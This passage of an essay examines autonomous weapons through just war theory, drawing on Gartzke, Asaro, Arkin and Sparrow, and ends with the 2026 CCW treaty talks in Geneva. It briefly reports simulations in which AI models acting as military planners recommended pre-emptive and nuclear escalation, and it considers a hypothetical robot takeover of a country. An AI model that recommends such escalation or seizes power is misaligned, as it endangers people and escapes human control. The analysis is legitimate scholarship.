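Robots would make a larger difference in wars that an air force cannot win alone. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, observes that occupying a country takes many people, and thinks that this helped to end European colonial rule. Cheap machines that could patrol streets might make occupation attractive again. Gartzke writes mainly about remotely operated machines, but autonomous ones would reduce the number of people needed even further, because they would not each need an operator.

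Gartzke doubts, however, that wars between machines and people, or between two armies of machines, would stay bloodless. He argues that fighting helps to settle a dispute by revealing how much each side will sacrifice to win. A country that risks only machines reveals little about this. If it destroys the enemy's machines, the enemy can still refuse to give in, just as Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait while coalition aircraft bombed Iraq in 1991. He concludes that one side will eventually have to hurt people to force a decision, and that with few soldiers left on the battlefield, those people will be civilians.

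The weaker side has a particular reason to attack civilians, because a country that fights with machines has shown that it dislikes losing people and may not care much about the war. Gartzke recalls that 18 American deaths in Mogadishu were enough to make Clinton withdraw. The stronger side may also attack civilians. Britain and the United States built bombers before the Second World War partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches, then bombed cities because they could not hit military targets accurately.

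Gartzke therefore expects conflicts to become more frequent but less decisive. His argument is a theory illustrated with historical examples, and it leaves some doubt about the number of wars. He also writes that robots will mainly change where conflicts happen, because some weak states will give in without a fight while strong states will intervene in places they used to ignore.

Leaders who foresee attacks on their own civilians may become cautious again, but Di Nucci raises the possibility that voters will tolerate deaths from terrorism more easily than soldiers' deaths, because they are less likely to attribute terrorism deaths to their government's military policy. A leader could then start a war at little political risk even though more of the country's own people would die as a result.

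When both sides have robots, using them may not spare soldiers at all. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, describe how Russia and Ukraine have both used large numbers of loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Some need a person to choose the target, while others can track one by themselves. Soldiers have still died in enormous numbers in that war, many in drone attacks. A leader who expects the enemy to have similar weapons cannot promise the public a war without casualties.

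### The claim in writing about AI risk

Writers on the dangers of AI have applied the threshold argument to autonomous weapons, sometimes as though research had confirmed it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, write that studies suggest countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can use autonomous systems instead of human troops. In that paragraph they cite only the work by Simmons-Edler and colleagues.

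Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote their paper to warn the public and AI researchers about the risks of autonomous weapons. They assume, for the sake of argument, that these weapons will harm no more civilians than conventional forces do, but still expect more wars. They think a powerful state could attack a weaker one with less opposition at home, and that rivals of similar strength would be readier to begin small clashes, which could then escalate. They cite two earlier works to support the claim that autonomous weapons make an invasion politically easier. The rest of the paper describes existing weapons, explains why their spread is hard to prevent and proposes remedies.

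So "studies suggest" is too strong. What Grey and Segerie describe would also have been difficult to observe, because although governments had autonomous weapons, none had enough to send in place of an army. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that China and Russia were aiming to begin automating their forces on a large scale only between 2028 and 2030.

Grey and Segerie also cite simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which AI models acting as military planners tended to recommend pre-emptive strikes and rapid escalation, sometimes with nuclear weapons. These results are a reason not to take military advice from those models, whether human soldiers or robots would carry it out. A wargame testing Asaro's argument would instead give human players the same crisis and vary only whether they had soldiers or robots to send.

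## Robots in combat, robots in power, and Asaro's turn to a ban

The threshold argument is about human leaders who choose a war and send machines to fight it. Asaro's chapter also considers machines as the cause of a war. According to the H+ account that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, Asaro asks, for example, whether a state would have just cause to intervene to prevent robots from taking over another country in a kind of revolution or civil war.

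Walzer's theory makes this hard to answer, because he generally forbids outsiders to take sides in a revolution. He thinks a people has a right to settle its own politics, even if it ends up with a tyrant. Foreigners may use force only in exceptional cases, such as stopping a massacre or mass enslavement. That exception would apply if the robots were slaughtering the population, and it would hardly matter that they were machines.

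A robot takeover without a massacre is a puzzle for just war theory. Suppose robots seize the ministries, harm nobody who doesn't resist, and then run the country competently. If they belong to the political community, this is a revolution and neighbouring states must stay out. If they are equipment, no political community has decided anything, and the ousted government may ask other states for help, as it might after a flood. The second description fits better, at least for the machines Asaro had in mind. He told H+ in 2009 that robots were a long way from being moral agents of the kind Kant described.

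A takeover by people using robots is more likely. In his 2010 interview, Asaro warned that robot armies could let small groups dominate large populations with few collaborators. He recalled that Hannah Arendt had thought such armies potentially more insidious than atomic weapons for this reason. This matters for intervention because Walzer wants foreigners to presume that a government roughly fits the people it rules. One reason to presume this is that a government needs many of its own citizens to serve in its army and police. Fifty officers with a hundred thousand robots would need almost no one else to serve, so neighbouring states would have less reason to presume that the country had chosen them. An invasion would still have to be proportionate and a last resort.

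### When a machine fires first

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, also warned that a weapon able to use lethal force without supervision could start or escalate a conflict against the wishes of political and military leaders. He compared this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems accelerated a fall of about 9% in the Dow Jones share index.

In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in automatic mode shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, after misidentifying them as enemy missiles. Britain and the United States were allies, so no war followed. If a battery had shot down a hostile neighbour's patrol aircraft, the neighbour would have had to decide quickly whether it was under attack.

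This would not obviously be aggression. Just war theory requires a legitimate authority to decide on war, and here none did. The machine cannot serve as that authority, because the condition exists to keep the decision with a government or another body that answers for a community. The neighbour may still destroy the battery if it keeps firing, but the absence of a decision affects what the neighbour may do afterwards. If the owner switches the battery off, apologises and pays compensation, an invasion would fail the condition of last resort because a promising alternative to war exists. The owner has been reckless, which is a serious wrong but a different one from attempting conquest.

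The neighbour can't easily check whether an attack was a malfunction. A government could order an attack to test another country's defences and call it a malfunction, and if a machine really had malfunctioned, its government might not be believed.

The case is harder when a government delegates the decision in advance. Suppose a parliament votes for its machines to retaliate at once if anyone launches missiles at the country. A legitimate authority has made a conditional decision, and the machine only determines whether the condition holds. But whether retaliation is a last resort depends on things the parliament could not foresee, such as a call from the other side admitting that the launch was an accident.

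Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, argued that people would react too slowly to a nuclear attack. Asaro's own objection is that when such an attack is very improbable, malfunctions may be the greater danger. As a hypothetical example, if the yearly chance of a surprise attack were 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm that triggers retaliation were 1 in 1,000, the system would be ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to face the attack it was built for. Better engineering could make such a false alarm less likely than an attack, so this is an argument against particular systems.

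### A soldier or a weapon

Asaro refers to robotic soldiers in his abstract, but a robot fits badly into the role Walzer gives to soldiers. It has no life to risk and no loyalty for a state to exploit, and destroying it wrongs nobody, except perhaps its owner.

The person who launches a robot does the killing if the robot is a weapon, but if it is more like a soldier, the robot itself does, and its victim may have a complaint that someone killed by a shell does not. This distinction matters to Sparrow's argument in *Robots and Respect*. He thinks that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, but concedes that the strongest version of the argument requires the robot itself to be the killer. If the robot is only a means, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention.

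Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins reached a similar conclusion in 2020 from the moral equality of soldiers, which they treat as a kind of contract. Soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life. A soldier cannot pass the resulting permission to attack on to a machine that lacks this understanding, so a commander who sends such a machine into combat breaks the contract.

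The contract is an odd one for conscripts, who agreed to very little. It is also hard to see why soldiers who accept the risk of artillery and mines, which understand nothing either, would insist on a human killer. Answering that a shell doesn't choose its victim implies that the robot does, and the argument then depends on the assumption that the robot is more than a weapon.

### When one side risks nobody

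Remotely operated weapons also strain the moral equality of soldiers, because one army can kill while its own soldiers stay out of reach. The equality holds in principle, since a drone pilot in uniform is a combatant whom the enemy may kill, but this right is of little use if he works on another continent. Asaro worried that soldiers who fight from air-conditioned rooms come to resemble civilians, and that this lends credence to terrorists who call civilians legitimate targets. The terrorists' inference is bad, because a pilot's work does not make his neighbours combatants. But a machine that needs no pilot would leave the enemy with even fewer people it could lawfully attack.

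The side with the robots must also justify its killing. Asaro said in 2010 that, on a rights-based view of just war theory, a person in uniform is a legitimate target only if he also poses an actual threat. Asaro asked whether a threat to a robot alone would count. Roff's doubt about killing to protect property concerned a whole war, but it also applies to a single firefight.

Suppose three riflemen are each shooting at a robot. The first is defending a barracks, and nobody from the robot's side is within 500 miles. The second is covering a mortar crew that is shelling a village. The third will attack the human soldiers behind the robot once he has destroyed it. Killing the second or third is easy to justify because they threaten people, but the first threatens only a machine. To justify killing him, one must show that the barracks is part of a threat to somebody, usually by appealing to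 the purpose of the war. A country resisting an invasion can make that appeal, but the invader cannot. The right to kill him would then depend on whose cause is just. Walzer rejects this view because he holds that soldiers on both sides are moral equals, while McMahan and other revisionists have always accepted it.

An army that risks only machines can also follow stricter rules, because if a robot waits to be sure that a stranger is hostile, the army may lose some money but not a soldier's life.

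### Whether robots could obey the rules

The roboticist Ronald Arkin emphasizes this advantage. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he assumes that people will go on fighting wars. He believes robots could fight them with fewer atrocities, since they also feel neither panic nor a desire for revenge. He has proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks a planned attack against the laws of war and the orders in force, and stops the robot if the attack would violate them.

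Schulzke (2011), in *Robots as weapons in just wars*, agreed that robots lack most of the impairments that interfere with human judgement in battle. He thought armies could use them justly by programming them to attack only the most clearly hostile targets. But he advised against sending them to fight insurgents, because the robots might alienate the local population and escalate the fighting.

Asaro conceded much of this. He told H+ that robots might be better than people at distinguishing civilians from combatants. In 2010 he suggested that commando raids in Afghanistan killed more civilians than drones did partly because commandos are vulnerable and want to stay alive, which supports Arkin's point about self-preservation. He even liked the ethical governor as a safety catch that would warn a human operator and require a deliberate override. But he denied that it could outperform people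 in general, because real battles keep producing situations its designers did not foresee.

Asaro also argued that a robot which matched or surpassed human soldiers at discrimination still should not make the decision to kill, because discrimination is necessary for ethical killing but not sufficient. A machine that never mistook a farmer for a soldier might still kill soldiers who were retreating just before an inevitable surrender. Asaro said international law permits this but people generally consider it immoral.

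Proportionality is a bigger obstacle, in his view, because no algorithm supplies the values it requires. His example is a military installation next to a school. Software might estimate a 30% chance that the blast would reach the classrooms, but deciding whether to attack also requires a figure for how much the installation is worth in children's lives, and a person has to supply it. Asaro accepts that decision theorists can produce such figures, but they do so by collecting people's preferences or market choices. A programmer who enters the figure therefore makes the human judgement in advance, without having seen the school.

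Arkin's supporters can reply that a commander could make this judgement and leave the rest to the robot. If she decides that the installation is worth attacking at night, when the school is empty, the robot only has to find it. Asaro admits that such cases are harder to oppose. Where the alternative is a cruise missile, robots might spare more civilians, and he thinks the choice of robots makes little difference if the people in charge take full responsibility for the result. He fears that they won't, and will blame a safety mechanism that was supposed to stop the robot from killing children.

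Sparrow takes a similar view of the dispute in *Robots and Respect*. He thinks using autonomous weapons against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he finds the usual criticisms do not rule out constrained uses against certain kinds of target.

Part of Asaro's case rests on his prediction that machines would, for the foreseeable future, lack the social, cultural and linguistic understanding needed to tell a frightened man defending his family from an organised fighter. Machines have become much better at interpreting language and images since 2010, so this is the part of his case most likely to fail. His view about who should make the decision doesn't depend on the prediction.

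Asaro also worried that robots could obey every rule while war became worse for civilians. He said that in American wars over the past century, the ratio of civilians to soldiers killed had risen as technology advanced. He gave no figures, and the ratio is a poor measure of what he feared. If a war that would have killed 1,000 soldiers and 1,000 civilians kills only 200 of the soldiers, the ratio rises from one civilian per soldier to five, though no more civilians die. Showing that risk has moved from soldiers to civilians would require evidence that civilians are in more danger than they would otherwise have been.

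### From a mixed verdict to a treaty

These arguments help explain why Asaro concluded in 2008 that robot soldiers are neither wholly acceptable nor wholly unacceptable under Walzer's theory. The theory is a way to judge wars and the actions of those who fight them, and the same robot could defend a border or help seize an oilfield.

By 2010 Asaro saw this as the theory's fundamental weakness. He said it cannot provide a definitive argument against any military technology that both sides consent to use against each other. Walzer, for example, finds no basic moral objection to feathered arrows once the tribes agree to them.

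The diagnosis is slightly too broad, because two armies cannot consent on behalf of civilians. A weapon that kills indiscriminately is wrong even if both sides agree to use it, and Asaro makes an exception for the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines for this reason. The people who suffer when war becomes easier to start have not consented either. But under Walzer's theory, the leaders who start an unjust war are to blame, so the theory still provides no decisive objection to their weapons.

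States can ban a weapon by treaty even if it is not inherently unjust. Asaro points out that they have banned blinding lasers, although blinding a soldier is milder than killing him. He also favours banning weapons in space. They are not inherently unjust, but debris from a few destroyed satellites could start a chain of collisions that ruined the orbits everyone uses. In his view, treaties depend mostly on whether states see a mutual interest in them.

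Asaro therefore called for an international ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement of "significant human involvement" in any use of lethal force, leaving negotiators to work out what that means. He expected some people to build the weapons illegally, but thought a ban would shrink the market and slow development, and that terrorists would struggle to invent weapons they could otherwise copy from armies.

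His explanation of the landmine treaty's success was less encouraging for a ban on autonomous weapons, which might greatly affect the balance of power. He said the treaty succeeded because injured children caused outrage, minefields were expensive to clear, and mines had limited uses and hardly affected that balance.

Asaro received the interviewer's questions in the summer of 2009. That September he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. In its mission statement, the committee urged governments to discuss prohibiting the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous machines.

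### A ban based on human rights

In the 2012 article, Asaro gave the ban a new basis in the rights to life and to due process. Others may override these rights only under limited conditions, and somebody has to determine whether those conditions hold. He concludes that states and individuals have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined, in each case, that doing so is morally and legally legitimate. He finds the same requirement implicit in the law of war, whose rules on discrimination, proportionality and necessity all call for judgement, so a treaty would make an existing duty explicit.

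ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* disagrees about where the duty comes from. It presents human control as a new principle, because nobody had needed it before machines became capable enough. The principle is consistent with just war theory and existing law but not necessarily derivable from them.

Asaro's argument would also apply to robots that police a crowd or guard a prison, and to a machine that made no mistakes in a perfectly just war. But the requirement to consider "each and every case" is difficult because human soldiers don't always meet it either. A soldier who fires into a line of trees has not considered every person he might hit. An officer who sends a munition to attack any tank within a few miles has made a judgment, but not about each crew. And if machines turned out to kill fewer civilians, civilians might ask how a ban protected their right to life. Asaro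 would answer that an automated process cannot give a human life the consideration it is due. This answer treats the lack of consideration as a wrong in itself, which may not persuade someone who mainly wants to survive.

Asaro mentions the threshold argument only briefly in the article, in a list of social and ethical concerns, and cites the 2008 chapter. The argument could not have supported this particular ban, because his definition of an autonomous weapon excludes Predator and Reaper drones. A state could obey the treaty and still fight abroad without risking its own people, as long as people at home decided when to fire. The ban would keep wars harder to start only where remote control fails or needs too many operators.

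### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which already bans blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Support for a treaty grew as a group of government experts drafted possible elements of one. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition campaigning for a treaty. By August 2026, the coalition counted more than 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. A Peruvian ambassador proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee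 chair proposes*).

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines, according to NPR (2026). At the midpoint of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

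Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that advocates for a treaty. Supporters began the week proposing to negotiate a binding protocol. By about 2 a.m. on 21 November, they were proposing only to negotiate an "instrument" whose legal force was unsettled. Russia reportedly still objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

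States therefore have until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, and it may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

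Critics of the campaign had expected something like this. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* argues that the major powers were obviously never going to accept a ban. Løvold thinks states that want a ban must now pursue it elsewhere. The landmine treaty is a precedent, since willing governments negotiated it outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind some of the states best able to deploy such weapons.

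The threshold argument is marginal in these talks. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly listed a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns about autonomous weapons. But the convention regulates how states fight, and the November drafts proposed to specify and codify international humanitarian law, the legal counterpart of *jus in bello*, which binds both sides whoever started the war. The Red Cross's objections also concerned how wars are fought. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line, however good the technology becomes, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. These objections are close to those in Asaro's 2012 article, and would apply even if autonomous weapons never caused an additional war.
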